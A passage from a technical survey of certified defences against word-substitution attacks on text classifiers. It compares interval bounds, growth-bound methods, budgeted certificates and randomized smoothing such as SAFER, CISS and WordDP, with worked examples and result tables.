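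Certified accuracy rose substantially. The table compares their own run of interval training with the same training on the new vectors, using a somewhat larger CNN than the 2019 one. Yelp is a collection of business reviews, and SST-2 is a set of short sentences from film reviews.

| Dataset | Interval training | With constrained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 76.73% | 84.78% |
| Yelp | 88.72% | 93.66% |
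| SST-2 | 69.15% | 76.95% |

These figures are certified accuracies. Even one round of ordinary training on top of the constrained vectors gave 72.37% on IMDB, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the size of the input boxes.

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on only part of each synonym list and then certified them against the full list. Interval training alone did much worse as the share of synonyms used in training shrank, whereas the constrained vectors with ordinary training held fairly steady. This is useful if the defender's lists are incomplete, though the certificate still covers only the lists used for certification. The method has not been extended to BERT, where the bounds on attention remain too loose.

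### Bounding slopes and curvature

A different route is to limit how quickly the output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, introduced the Growth Bound Matrix, a table M whose entry Mᵢⱼ is a ceiling on the slope of output i with respect to input coordinate j, anywhere in the input domain. If a substitution moves coordinate j by dⱼ, then output i cannot move by more than

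Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |dⱼ|.

In the one-coordinate example, every slope is 1. The noun can move by at most 0.1 and the adjective by at most 0.4, so the original score of 1.0 can fall no lower than 0.5, the same lower limit as before. The upper limit is 1.5, compared with 1.1 from the intervals, because the slope bound uses only the size of each move. It therefore allows for replacing "good" to raise the score by 0.4, even though neither substitute has a higher score.

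Training adds the sum of all the entries of M to the loss, which encourages the classifier to react weakly to its input. For an LSTM that reads in both directions (a BiLSTM), one pass through the IMDB data takes 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval training. Bouri and Saoud derived M for LSTMs, CNNs and S4, a newer kind of sequence network called a state space model.

In June 2026 Bouri and colleagues extended the method with the Smooth Growth Bound Tensor, or S-GBT. It still defines robustness over the unlimited anchored product, with up to eight neighbours per word. The tensor T limits curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes themselves change, and the bound on the movement of output i becomes

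Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |dⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |dⱼ| |dₖ|.

For any given network, the new formula cannot give a narrower interval than the old one. The first term was already a valid bound by itself, because M limits the slope over the whole domain, and the second term is never negative. The S-GBT paper describes the result as tighter certified robustness, but any improvement would have to come from training that produces networks with gentler slopes.

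The 2026 work covers BiLSTMs and CNNs. The CNN has to use a smooth activation function, tanh, because a ReLU network has zero curvature almost everywhere, so the new penalty would have no effect. For the BiLSTM, training computes the tensor only for the last cell in each direction. A certificate for a whole review would also have to account for how a substitution near the beginning affects every later cell and the final classification layer.

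Both papers report "certified robust accuracy", 84.3% on IMDB for the matrix and 90.7% for S-GBT on Yahoo! Answers, a topic-classification dataset. Both figures are accuracies under the PSO attack, not the share of texts with a certificate. PSO takes its substitutes from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words into units of meaning. Those substitutes may not be on the embedding-based lists that define the perturbation set, so the figures aren't even upper bounds on certified accuracy over that set.

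The two papers also report scores on different kinds of samples. Bouri and Saoud attacked 1,000 random test texts, while Bouri and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts that the classifier already labelled correctly, so S-GBT can score 90.7% under attack even though its clean accuracy is 63.3%. They reported this as a 23.4-point gain over the matrix's published 67.3%. Multiplying the S-GBT scores by clean accuracy makes them roughly comparable with the matrix's scores.

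| Dataset and network | Growth Bound Matrix, under PSO | S-GBT, as published | S-GBT, estimated share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 82% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 60% |

If the sampled texts are typical, S-GBT does worse than the earlier method in all four cases. It might still certify more texts over the anchored set, but we can't tell from the published scores. The 84.78% that Wang and colleagues obtained on IMDB in 2023 remains the stronger evidence for a guarantee over every combination of synonyms.

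## Limiting the number of changed words in bound-based certificates

A proof that covers every combination of synonyms also covers sentences in which nearly every word has changed, although attacks often need only a few changes. Limiting the number of changed words to a budget δ leaves a smaller set of sentences, which should be easier to certify. Interval bounds can't use this limit directly, because they bound each word separately and don't track how many words have changed.

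In the running example, "the film was good" scores 1.0 and the classifier needs more than 0.4 to label it positive. If only one word may change, the lowest-scoring sentence is "the film was decent", at 0.6. The box gives a lower bound of 0.5 because it includes "the picture was decent", which changes two words. Both scores are above 0.4, so the label stays positive either way, but in a review with fifty replaceable words the box would include sentences with all fifty changed.

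### Stretching the one-word changes

Huang and colleagues used a different shape in 2019. Their perturbation set contains every sentence that differs from the original at up to δ distinct positions, with each new word taken from the original word's list, so it is an anchored set. They enclose it as follows:

1. List the M sentences that differ from the original by one substitution. Write x₀ for the original sentence's vector (its word vectors joined end to end) and p₁, …, p_M for the others.
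2. Stretch each of these away from the original by a factor of δ, which gives the points vₘ = x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀).
3. Take every weighted average of x₀ and the stretched points. Huang and colleagues call this region a simplex.

The simplex contains every allowed sentence because changes at different positions alter different parts of the vector, so they simply add up. A sentence with k changes, where k is at most δ, has the vector

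x₀ + Σ(pₘ − x₀) = (1 − k/δ) · x₀ + Σ (1/δ) · vₘ,

where the sums run over its k changes. The weights on the right are never negative and add up to one, so this is a weighted average of the corners.

With a budget of two, the running example gives these corners, plus the original at 1.0:

| Sentence with one change | Score | Score after stretching by two |
|---|---|---|
| the movie was good | 1.1 | 1.2 |
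| the picture was good | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| the film was decent | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| the film was fine | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With a budget of one, there is no stretching, and the lower bound of 0.6 is exact. With a budget of two, the bound drops to 0.2 and certification fails, even though the worst real sentence, "the picture was decent", scores 0.5. The plain box certifies the same nine sentences.

When the scores add up, the two shapes are easy to compare. Let dᵢ be the largest fall in the score that a change at position i can cause. The box allows a total fall equal to the sum of all the dᵢ, while the simplex allows δ times the largest dᵢ. The true worst case is the sum of the δ largest. In the example, the falls are 0.1 for the noun and 0.4 for the adjective, so the box allows 0.5 and the simplex 0.8. But for a sentence with ten words that can each lower the score by 0.1 and a budget of three, the simplex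 allows 0.3, which is exact, and the box allows 1.0.

No sentence has the score of 0.2, which comes from moving "good" to "decent" and then going the same distance again. This stretching is an artefact of the relaxation, and the certificate gives no guarantee about chained substitutions. The next word in the chain, "adequate", scores 0.3 and falls inside the stretched range only by luck. The stretched point lies on the straight line through "good" and "decent", whereas the next word in a chain can lie in any direction and at any distance. With hundreds of coordinates per word, "adequate" would almost certainly fall outside the simplex.

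Drawing a box around the simplex at the input would lose the benefit of limiting the number of changed words. Even for a single change, the box would cover [−0.1, 0.1] for the noun and [0.6, 1.0] for the adjective, the same ranges as the box for all nine sentences. Huang and colleagues therefore pass every corner through the network's first layer before recording the lowest and highest value of each output. This gives exact limits for the simplex at that layer, because a weighted sum reaches its extremes at the corners and a monotone activation function preserves their order. The ordinary interval rules apply from the second layer on.

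Even then, the limit on changed words loses much of its effect. The first layer of their word-level network reads five words at a time, and the lower bound on each output is computed as if the changes fell within that output's five words. When a later layer averages the outputs, the result can include a worst-case change in every window, even if only one word may change. The certificate remains valid, but it is harder to obtain than such a small limit suggests.

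### What checking every variant found

Huang and colleagues exhaustively checked synonym substitutions in SST film-review sentences. They took the synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and kept only pairs with matching parts of speech. Each test sentence had at most 49 variants with one change, 674 with two and 5,136 with three. The table shows their results for up to three changes.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with every variant checked |
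|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Random substitutions added | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Simplex and interval bounds | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The 76.5% comes from enumeration, and the share that the bounds themselves proved can only be equal or lower. Training with the bounds gained 1.9 points over adversarial training and lost 3.3 points on unaltered text. That is a modest benefit, and for sentences this short a defender could run the classifier on all 5,136 variants instead. Bounds are more useful where enumeration is impractical. Huang and colleagues could not check every synonym variant once the budget reached six, but verification with the bounds takes about two passes through the network whatever the budget.

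The exhaustive check also found errors that the attack had missed. One classifier labelled a review positive when it praised the kind of romp that Hollywood "too rarely provides", but negative when "gives" replaced "provides". Replacing "loudly" with "aloud" produced another such error. Each substitution counts as one changed word. The first preserves the meaning, but "fails aloud in execution" is barely English, even though "aloud" is on the list of allowed substitutes for "loudly".

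The bounds depended on the distance between the listed words as well as their number. Huang and colleagues suspected that the corners of the simplex were too far apart for useful bounds, so they repeated the experiment with counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms closer together. For an ordinarily trained network and a budget of one, this change let the bounds verify up to 33.2% more sentences. They tested only shallow convolutional networks and expected the bounds to loosen as layers were added.

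### Counting changes exactly with linear bounds

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, apply the budget to the sentence as a whole. Their software, auto_LiRPA, encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the word vectors instead of between two constants. If the input v of a ReLU lies between −1.5 and 1.5, for example, interval bounds say only that the output lies between 0 and 1.5. A linear upper bound is 0.5v + 0.75, which still depends on v. Combining such lines through all the layers gives a lower bound on the output of the form

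b + a₁(w₁) + a₂(w₂) + … + aₙ(wₙ),

where b is a constant and aᵢ(w) is the contribution of word w at position i. Each word keeps its own term until the end, so the last step can count how many have changed.

That step uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building up the answers to smaller ones. Let g(i, j) be the lowest value that the first i terms, plus b, can reach with exactly j changes. Then

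g(i, j) = min{ g(i−1, j) + aᵢ(xᵢ), g(i−1, j−1) + min aᵢ(w) },

where the inner minimum runs over the words in S(x,i) other than xᵢ. The first option keeps the original word, and the other spends one change on the most damaging substitute. With no changes, g(i, 0) is just b plus the contributions of the original words. The lower bound for the sentence is the smallest of g(n, 0), …, g(n, δ).

In the running example, b is 0 and the contributions are the word scores. A dash marks an impossible number of changes.

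| Words read so far | No changes | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | – | – |
| the film | 0 | −0.1 | – |
| the film was | 0 | −0.1 | – |
| the film was good | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The 0.6 in the last row is the smaller of two totals: 0.9 for changing the noun and keeping "good", and 0.6 for keeping the noun and changing "good" to "decent". The bound is therefore 0.6 for a budget of one and 0.5 for a budget of two. Both are exact, and both certify the sentence. The work grows with n times δ, plus one look at each listed word, instead of with the number of sentences. (Because the terms add up independently, sorting the possible falls and subtracting the δ largest would give the same answer.)

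The count is exact only for the linear bound, which may lie well below the network's true output. For training, Xu and colleagues use a version that computes the ranges inside the network with interval bounds and accounts for the budget only in the final step.

The experiments covered LSTMs and Transformers (the type of network behind BERT) on SST-2, with up to six changed words. The table gives the certified accuracy for each limit. Results for networks trained for six changes are averages over five runs.

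| Network and training | Bounds used | Unaltered text | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 | δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary | Interval | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Transformer, ordinary | Linear throughout | 82.0% | 65.0% | 51.2% | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Transformer, trained for one change | Interval, then linear | 79.2% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Transformer, trained for six changes | Interval, then linear | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
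| LSTM, ordinary | Linear throughout | 84.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM, trained for six changes | Interval, then linear | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

The budget makes a large difference for the ordinary Transformer, and linear bounds certify many sentences on which intervals fail. It makes almost no difference for networks trained for six changes. The row for one change comes from a training schedule that concentrated on small budgets, but its Transformer did no better at δ = 1 than the one trained for six changes, and only 0.7 points better on unaltered text. Part of the reason may be that the intervals used in training ignore the number of changes, so the network becomes robust to many simultaneous changes anyway. SST-2 sentences are also short, and a budget of six doesn't rule out any substitutions in a sentence with six or fewer replaceable words.

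### Rules that each have a count

Attackers can also delete, insert or duplicate words. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, let users define a perturbation set as a list of rules with separate budgets,

{(T₁, δ₁), (T₂, δ₂), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}.

Each rule Tᵢ has a pattern that selects pieces of text and a function that gives the allowed replacements. One rule might delete "the" or "to", and another might replace a word with a synonym. Rule Tᵢ may apply at most δᵢ times.

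"Apply a synonym rule up to twice" could mean changing two words once each or changing one word twice. One of the paper's examples replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and applying that rule twice to "This is nice!" produces no sentences beyond those produced by applying it once. This fits both readings, because the rule has no entry for "enjoyable" or "pleasant". A rule that replaces "good" with "decent" and "decent" with "adequate" would distinguish them. If the rule could act on its own output, a budget of two would allow "the film was good" to become "the film was adequate".

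The formal definition rules this out. It selects non-overlapping pieces of the original string that match the patterns, with at most δᵢ pieces for rule Tᵢ, and replaces them all in parallel. The original contains no "decent", so "adequate" is unreachable however large the budget. Nor can one rule alter another's output. If one rule produces "pleasant", a rule that swaps neighbouring vowels can't then change the "ea" in it. The perturbation set is therefore anchored to the original, although its sentences may differ from it in length.

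A3T, the training method in the 2020 paper, is less strict. It searches for damaging uses of some rules and covers the others with a stretched region like Huang and colleagues' simplex, using δ₁ + … + δₙ as the stretching factor. It builds this region around sentences the search has altered. For example, the search can duplicate "good", and the region around the result includes "good fine", although the formal definition allows only one rule to touch each original word. Synonym chains still don't arise in the experiments, because Zhang and colleagues handle all synonym substitutions in the stretched region and use each rule's list only once.

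A3T provides no certificate because its search can miss the worst case. Zhang and colleagues combined search with stretching because stretching alone can be very loose. They tested a character-level network on SST-2, allowing one swap of neighbouring letters and one keyboard typo. Accuracy on unaltered text was 58.8% when training used the stretched region for both changes, 70.2% when a search handled the swaps, and 77.0% with ordinary training.

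### Carrying the count through an LSTM

A year later, the same three researchers turned this rule language into a certificate. Their paper, *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021), presented ARC, which tracks the budget as the LSTM processes each word. The LSTM's state is a list of numbers that summarizes the words so far. Many altered sentences begin with the same words, so ARC computes the states for a shared beginning once and reuses them.

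If the only rule is synonym substitution, let H(i, c) be the set of states that the LSTM can reach after i words with exactly c changes. It combines

- the states reached by reading the original word xᵢ from a state in H(i−1, c), and
- the states reached by reading a substitute for xᵢ from a state in H(i−1, c−1).

This has the same structure as Xu and colleagues' recurrence, but it operates inside the network instead of on a linear bound at the end. The full version keeps a separate count for each rule. It also tracks both the number of original words the LSTM has processed and the number of words in the altered text, because deletions and insertions make these numbers differ. The replacements always come from pieces of the original string.

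The sets of states would soon become enormous, so ARC encloses each in an interval. To combine two sets, it takes the smallest interval that contains both. If the state in the running example is just the total score so far, changing the noun gives [0.9, 1.1] and changing the adjective gives [0.6, 0.7]. The combined interval is [0.6, 1.1], which includes 0.8 although no sentence with one change has that score, but its lower bound of 0.6 is exact. With two changes the interval is [0.5, 0.8], so ARC certifies the sentence for either budget.

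Joining adds impossible states at almost every word, and in a real LSTM each interval feeds into the next step. Bouri and colleagues write that ARC becomes less effective as the number of allowed substitutions grows, as one would expect from repeated joins. Computation grows in proportion to sentence length, but it also grows with the product of the budgets.

Zhang and colleagues claim that ARC "subsumes" the 2020 work by Xu and colleagues because it handles arbitrary string transformations. This is fair for the types of edit, but ARC works only on networks that build up a state step by step, such as LSTMs and their tree-shaped relatives, while auto_LiRPA also covers Transformers.

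### What one unit of budget can buy

All these budgets limit the number of changes to the original, but not the size of each change. In the running example, replacing "film" with "picture" lowers the score by 0.1 and replacing "good" with "decent" lowers it by 0.4, but each counts as one change.

Raising the limit can reduce accuracy much more for some types of edit than for others. Zhang and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier with A3T against duplicated words and synonyms, then enumerated all the variants allowed under different limits. Raising the limit from one to four lowered exhaustive accuracy by 1.9% for synonyms and by 11.4% for duplicated words. The synonym rule was unusually mild, since it allowed only the closest synonym of each word.

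A limit on the number of changed words also doesn't limit the combined effect of the changes. In another of their examples, two substitutions turn a review's praise for "a dream cast" into "a dreaming casting", and an ordinarily trained classifier changes its label from positive to negative. Each new word is the listed synonym of the word it replaced, but "dream" meant "ideal" only because it stood before "cast", so the compliment is lost. A budget of two substitutions allows this as readily as two harmless changes in separate clauses.

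Limiting the number of changed words can't replace anchoring either. Xu and colleagues' recurrence would work equally well if the substitution lists contained whole synonym components, and "the film was adequate" would still count as a single substitution.

Limiting the combined size of the changes would require a distance for the whole sentence. The growth bounds that Bouri and colleagues use add up how far each coordinate moves, but only to limit the change in the classifier's output.

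## Randomized smoothing with synonym noise: SAFER

Interval bounds are too loose to certify a network as deep as BERT. SAFER, which Ye and colleagues presented in July 2020, avoids this problem because it needs only the classifier's output labels. It runs the classifier on thousands of randomly altered copies of a sentence, counts the labels as votes and calculates how far an attacker's substitutions could shift the result. This works for BERT and for character-level networks, which have no word vectors to bound.

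The guarantee covers an anchored set in which at most R words are replaced, but the random noise still draws on chains of synonyms. These chains can make the classifier treat "good" and "mediocre" as the same word, even if "mediocre" isn't on the synonym list for "good".

### Voting over random sentences

To classify a sentence x, SAFER draws a random sentence Z by replacing every word xᵢ with a word from its noise set N(xᵢ), which includes xᵢ itself. Every word in the noise set is equally likely, and the draw at one position doesn't affect the others. (Ye and colleagues call N(w) a "perturbation set", although it isn't the set that the certificate covers.) Write f for the original classifier and

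p_c(x) = the probability that f(Z) = c.

The smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest p_c(x). Because f has to classify altered sentences, its training data contain the same random substitutions. With BERT, this training adjusts only the top layer.

In the running example, "good", "decent" and "fine" clear the classifier's threshold of 0.4 with any of the three nouns, while "adequate" fails, and so does "mediocre" if it scores lower still. Suppose the noise sets have three words each:

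| Adjective after "the film was" | Noise set | Share of positive votes | Smoothed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good, fine, decent | 1 | positive |
| fine | fine, good, decent | 1 | positive |
| decent | decent, good, adequate | 2/3 | positive |
| adequate | adequate, decent, mediocre | 1/3 | negative |
| mediocre | mediocre, adequate, decent | 1/3 | negative |

"Film", "movie" and "picture" all have the same noise set, which consists of those three words.

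### How far substitutions can move the vote

The proof compares the random sentences drawn for the original x with those drawn for an attacked sentence x′:

1. Assume that a word and its synonyms have noise sets of equal size. Then x and x′ have pools of equal size, and every sentence in either pool is equally likely.
2. A random sentence belongs to both pools if, at every position, its word is in both N(xᵢ) and N(x′ᵢ). The positions draw independently, so the shared part of the pool is the product of |N(xᵢ) ∩ N(x′ᵢ)| / |N(xᵢ)| over all positions. An unchanged word contributes a factor of 1.
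3. The classifier f gives a shared sentence the same label whichever pool it came from. Only the unshared part, a fraction q of each pool, can change the vote. At worst, all of x's unshared sentences have label c and none of x′'s do, so p_c falls by q.
4. Let o(w), the overlap of w, be the smallest value of |N(w) ∩ N(w′)| / |N(w)| for any w′ in S(w). An attacker does the most damage by changing the R words with the smallest overlaps.

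If o₁, …, o_R are those R smallest overlaps, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

q_X = 1 − o₁ · o₂ · … · o_R.

Write p_y for the correct label's share and p_B for the runner-up's. The attack can lower p_y by at most q_X and raise p_B by at most q_X, so the sentence earns a certificate if

p_y − p_B − 2q_X > 0.

Because SAFER draws the word at each position independently, it can multiply the overlaps across positions. It also doesn't need to search through combinations of changes, because the worst substitute at one position is the worst regardless of changes elsewhere. If a language model filtered the random sentences for fluency, the draws would depend on one another and this calculation would no longer apply. Without such a filter, some of the random sentences are bound to be clumsy.

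In the example, "good" shares two of its three noise words with "decent", so its overlap is 2/3. The noun's overlap is 1. This gives q_X = 1/3 even if both words may change. The test then gives 1 − 0 − 2/3 = 1/3, so "the film was good" earns a certificate. Under the bound, an attack can't push the positive share below 2/3, which is exactly the share for "the film was decent".

Ye and colleagues prove that some classifier always reaches these limits, so a tighter bound would need more information than the two vote shares.

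Step 4 applies the anchoring by taking the minimum over only the listed synonyms of the original word. If an attacker could follow the chain to "adequate", the overlap would fall to 1/3 and q_X would rise to 2/3, so the test would fail even with a unanimous vote.

### How many changes the vote can absorb

Suppose 95% of the random copies get the correct label and 5% get the runner-up. The test then requires q_X to be below 0.45, so the product of the overlaps must exceed 0.55. With an overlap of 0.95 per word, the product is 0.569 after 11 changes and 0.540 after 12, so the certificate can cover at most 11 changed words. Covering 200 would require an overlap of about 0.997 per word.

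These are true probabilities, and nobody can compute them exactly for a long review. SAFER estimates them from 5,000 random sentences, then requires the estimated margin p_y − p_B − 2q_X to exceed an allowance for sampling error,

2 · √[(ln(1/α) + ln C) / (2n)],

where n is the number of random sentences, C is the number of labels and α is the accepted chance of a false certificate. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its true value. With n = 5,000, α = 0.01 and two labels, the allowance is 0.046. If the 95% and 5% are sample estimates, this reduces the limit from 11 words to 10.

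The 1% risk applies to each sentence separately, so a few certificates among 1,250 test reviews could be false. More sampling reduces the allowance but doesn't affect q_X.

The experiments set R to the length of the sentence, so the attacker may change every word that has a synonym. With noise sets of 100 words, the highest overlap below 1 is 0.99. Even if all 5,000 random copies get the correct label, the test allows at most 64 words with that overlap. A certified review of 200 words must therefore contain at least 136 words whose overlap is exactly 1.

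### How "good" and "mediocre" can become the same word

Overlaps of exactly 1 are possible because of how Ye and colleagues build the noise sets. They put two words on each other's synonym lists if the words' vectors have a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of at least 0.8. The vectors are counter-fitted GloVe vectors with some further processing. They then find each word's synonym component and choose a size K:

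- If the component has more than K words, the noise set is the K words in it that are most similar to w.
- If it has K words or fewer, the noise set is the whole component.

The default is K = 100. A word and its synonyms are always in the same component, so their noise sets are the same size, as the proof requires.

Any two words v and w in a component of at most K words have the same noise set, which is the whole component. Replacing v with w therefore doesn't change the distribution of random sentences, so every label keeps its share of the vote, whatever the base classifier does. The smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same, however many links the chain between v and w has. This follows from the definitions, though Ye and colleagues don't state it.

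If no other words join the chain, "good", "decent", "fine", "adequate" and "mediocre" form a component of five, so with K = 100 all five have the same noise set. "The film was good" and "the film was mediocre" now draw from the same 15 random sentences. Nine of these contain "good", "decent" or "fine" and get a positive label.

| | Noise sets of three words | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap for "good" | 2/3 | 1 |
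| q_X if every word may change | 1/3 | 0 |
| Positive share for "the film was good" | 1 | 0.6 |
| Margin p_y − p_B − 2q_X | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Smoothed label for "the film was mediocre" | negative | positive |

The anchored set still contains only nine sentences, and its certificate is valid. But the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to give the same label to all 15 sentences, including the three that call the film mediocre. Retraining f could change that label, but the smoothed classifier would still get one of the two sentences wrong.

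Adding "adequate" to the allowed words made certification fail with interval bounds, but under SAFER's noise, the predictions on samples containing "adequate" or "mediocre" are outvoted by the rest. When a component is small, smoothing in effect merges its words, much as an encoder does by giving them all the same code.

A component slightly larger than K gives nearly the same result. Two sets of K words drawn from a component of m words must share at least 2K − m words. With K = 100 and a component of 110 words, any two words have an overlap of at least 0.9, again regardless of chain length. Once a component reaches 2K words, this lower bound falls to zero, and distant words can have entirely different noise.

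How often this happens in real reviews depends on the component sizes, which the SAFER paper doesn't report. The 19,122-word class found in 2019 is a poor guide to them because it came from lists with a different similarity rule and a limit of eight neighbours. The calculation for a 200-word review shows that overlaps of exactly 1 must be common in long certified reviews. A word with no synonyms also has an overlap of 1, which is harmless, but the published results don't separate these words from those in small components.

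### What the experiments found

Ye and colleagues varied K with a convolutional network on IMDB. The table adds two calculated columns. One gives the share of correctly labelled reviews that were also certified. The other gives the largest number of words that can have an overlap below 1, assuming a unanimous vote and the highest overlap below 1 that K allows.

| K | Accuracy on unaltered text | Certified accuracy | Correct labels that earned a certificate | Most words with overlap below 1 |
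|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 74% | 12 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 87% | 32 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 92% | 64 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 94% | 161 |
| 1000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 96% | 647 |

As K grows, the smoothed classifier becomes easier to certify but less accurate. At K = 1000 it labels only about two thirds of reviews correctly, where guessing would score 50%, but almost every correct label comes with a certificate. Some loss of accuracy is expected when the noise includes less similar words. Larger noise sets also contain more whole components, so the classifier loses some distinctions between words entirely.

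Accuracy on unaltered text is only 0.4 points lower at K = 100 than at K = 20, so any merging that happens at K = 100 does little harm on these reviews. A long review usually expresses its opinion in many words, so losing the difference between "good" and "mediocre" in one place may not change the classification. The running example has only one adjective, so it shows the problem at its worst.

With K = 100, the convolutional network's 81.16% was slightly above the 79.74% and 78.74% that Ye and colleagues got from the two 2019 interval methods. The 1.4-point lead could be due to chance, since the sample had only 1,250 reviews. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, SAFER certified 24.92% of 6,500 texts, compared with 14.00% and 12.36% for the interval methods. The gain is clearer here, but about three quarters of the texts still had no certificate for a correct label.

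Switching from a character-level network to BERT brought the larger gain, raising the IMDB result from 82.03% to 87.35%. Ordinary BERT had 91% accuracy on unaltered text and 20.1% under Jin and colleagues' attack. Ye and colleagues conclude that their version of BERT must score at least 87.35% under that attack, but this holds only if the attack takes its substitutes from SAFER's lists.

### The objection that unrelated words become connected

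Zhao and colleagues argue that SAFER's noise connects "semantically unrelated words", which makes the classifier worse at telling texts apart. Their 2022 experiments used the 2019 substitution lists, which are more complicated than SAFER's own. In those experiments, gaining robustness lowered SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%. The table shows each method's certified accuracy on both sets of lists.

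| Method | Network | IMDB, SAFER's lists | IMDB, 2019 lists | Yelp, 2019 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | CNN | 79.74% | 68.60% | 83.81% |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% | 69.20% | 80.63% |
| CISS | BERT with an interval-bound encoder | – | 76.45% | 90.58% |

On IMDB, interval bounds fall 11 points with the move to the 2019 lists, and SAFER falls 18. Interval bounds use no noise, so their fall suggests that the 2019 lists are harder to defend against even for a method without noise. SAFER's additional loss is what we would expect if the objection is right. If a component contains thousands of words, K probably has to be large before neighbouring words share nearly all their noise, and at that size the noise includes many unrelated words. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because the columns come from separate experiments and Zhao and colleagues required 99.9% confidence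 instead of 99%.

CISS, short for Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing, is their alternative. It adds noise to a numerical summary of the sentence instead of to its words:

1. A shallow convolutional encoder turns the sentence into a point s(x), a list of numbers.
2. From interval bounds over the whole anchored product set, CISS calculates a distance D that no allowed substitution can exceed.
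3. CISS adds random Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve with standard deviation σ, to s(x) and passes the result through a decoder to BERT.
4. If the correct label's share of the vote is at least p, with p above one half, the certificate holds when σ · Φ⁻¹(p) ≥ D. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

With σ = 1 and p = 0.95, the noise can cover distances up to 1.64. Training penalizes the classifier whenever D comes too close to this limit or exceeds it, so the encoder learns to place a sentence's allowed variants near one another. The intervals pass only through this shallow encoder, so they stay tighter than they would in BERT.

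CISS doesn't compute synonym components. The allowed words affect the certificate only through D, which uses the original words' lists. Training might still pull chained words together, as it can with constrained word vectors. But CISS doesn't force "good" and "mediocre" to have identical outputs, as SAFER does for words in the same small component.

### WordDP's synonym groups

WordDP, introduced by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, avoids SAFER's overlap calculation by using differential privacy. Differential privacy was designed to stop a database query from revealing any one person's record. It ensures that a small change in the data has little effect on the distribution of answers. WordDP treats a sentence as the database and its words as the records.

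WordDP draws random sentences with at most L substitutions and gives more weight to those that the classifier scores similarly to the input. A parameter ε controls how uneven the weights may be. WordDP certifies the input if the correct label's average score is more than e^(2ε) times that of every other label, after allowing for sampling error. Ignoring that allowance, an average score of 0.74 is enough with two labels and ε = 0.5. At ε = 1.5 the score must be above 0.95, and WordDP certifies almost no IMDB texts.

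WordDP assumes that all synonyms of a word have the same synonym set, so a synonym of a synonym is always a synonym of the original. An anchored set and a chained set then contain the same substitutes at each position. In the running example, the lists would have to either include "mediocre" as a synonym of "good" or break the chain between them. Lists based on word similarity don't normally divide into such closed groups, so the guarantee depends on building them that way.

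The proof also appears to need the original and attacked sentences to have the same pool of possible random sentences. This holds if L is large enough to change every replaceable word. With L = 1, "the picture was good" can become "the picture was decent", but "the film was good" can't, because that would take two changes. Under a privacy guarantee of this kind, any outcome possible for one sentence must also be possible for the other. The certificates for smaller L therefore seem to need a further argument.

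In tests by WordDP's developers, WordDP took 6.25 seconds per IMDB review and SAFER took 230.35. They attribute the difference to the time SAFER spends comparing noise sets. But the overlap between two words' noise sets doesn't depend on the sentence, so SAFER could compute the overlaps once for the whole vocabulary and store them.

The accuracy comparison is less informative. WordDP's best result on attacked IMDB reviews is 97.2%, but that counts only reviews whose unaltered versions were certified, while the figures for two of the rival defences also include uncertified reviews.

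### Later changes to the noise

SAFER gives every word in a noise set the same probability. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) consider this unrealistic and blame it for low certified accuracy. They use a staircase-shaped distribution, which makes closer synonyms more likely. This weighting would also weaken the merging effect. "Good" and "mediocre" could still replace each other, but each would appear more often in the random sentences generated from the sentence that contains it, so the two votes could differ.

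*UniT* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2023) kept SAFER's noise and test but added two terms to the training loss to improve the classifier that votes. One penalizes BERT if its internal summary of a sentence shifts when words change, and the other rewards a wide margin for the correct label. Certified accuracy rose from 85.36% to 89.04% on IMDB and by between 0.5 and 1.4 points on the other three datasets. But the reported accuracy on unaltered IMDB text is 87.87%. A classifier can't certify more correct labels than it gives, so the two IMDB figures must come from different samples or different versions of the classifier, which makes the gain hard to interpret.

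A separate version of UniT adds Gaussian noise directly to BERT's word vectors and so does without the interval bounds in CISS. If dᵢ is the greatest distance from the vector of word i to that of any listed synonym, the whole sentence can move by at most

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²).

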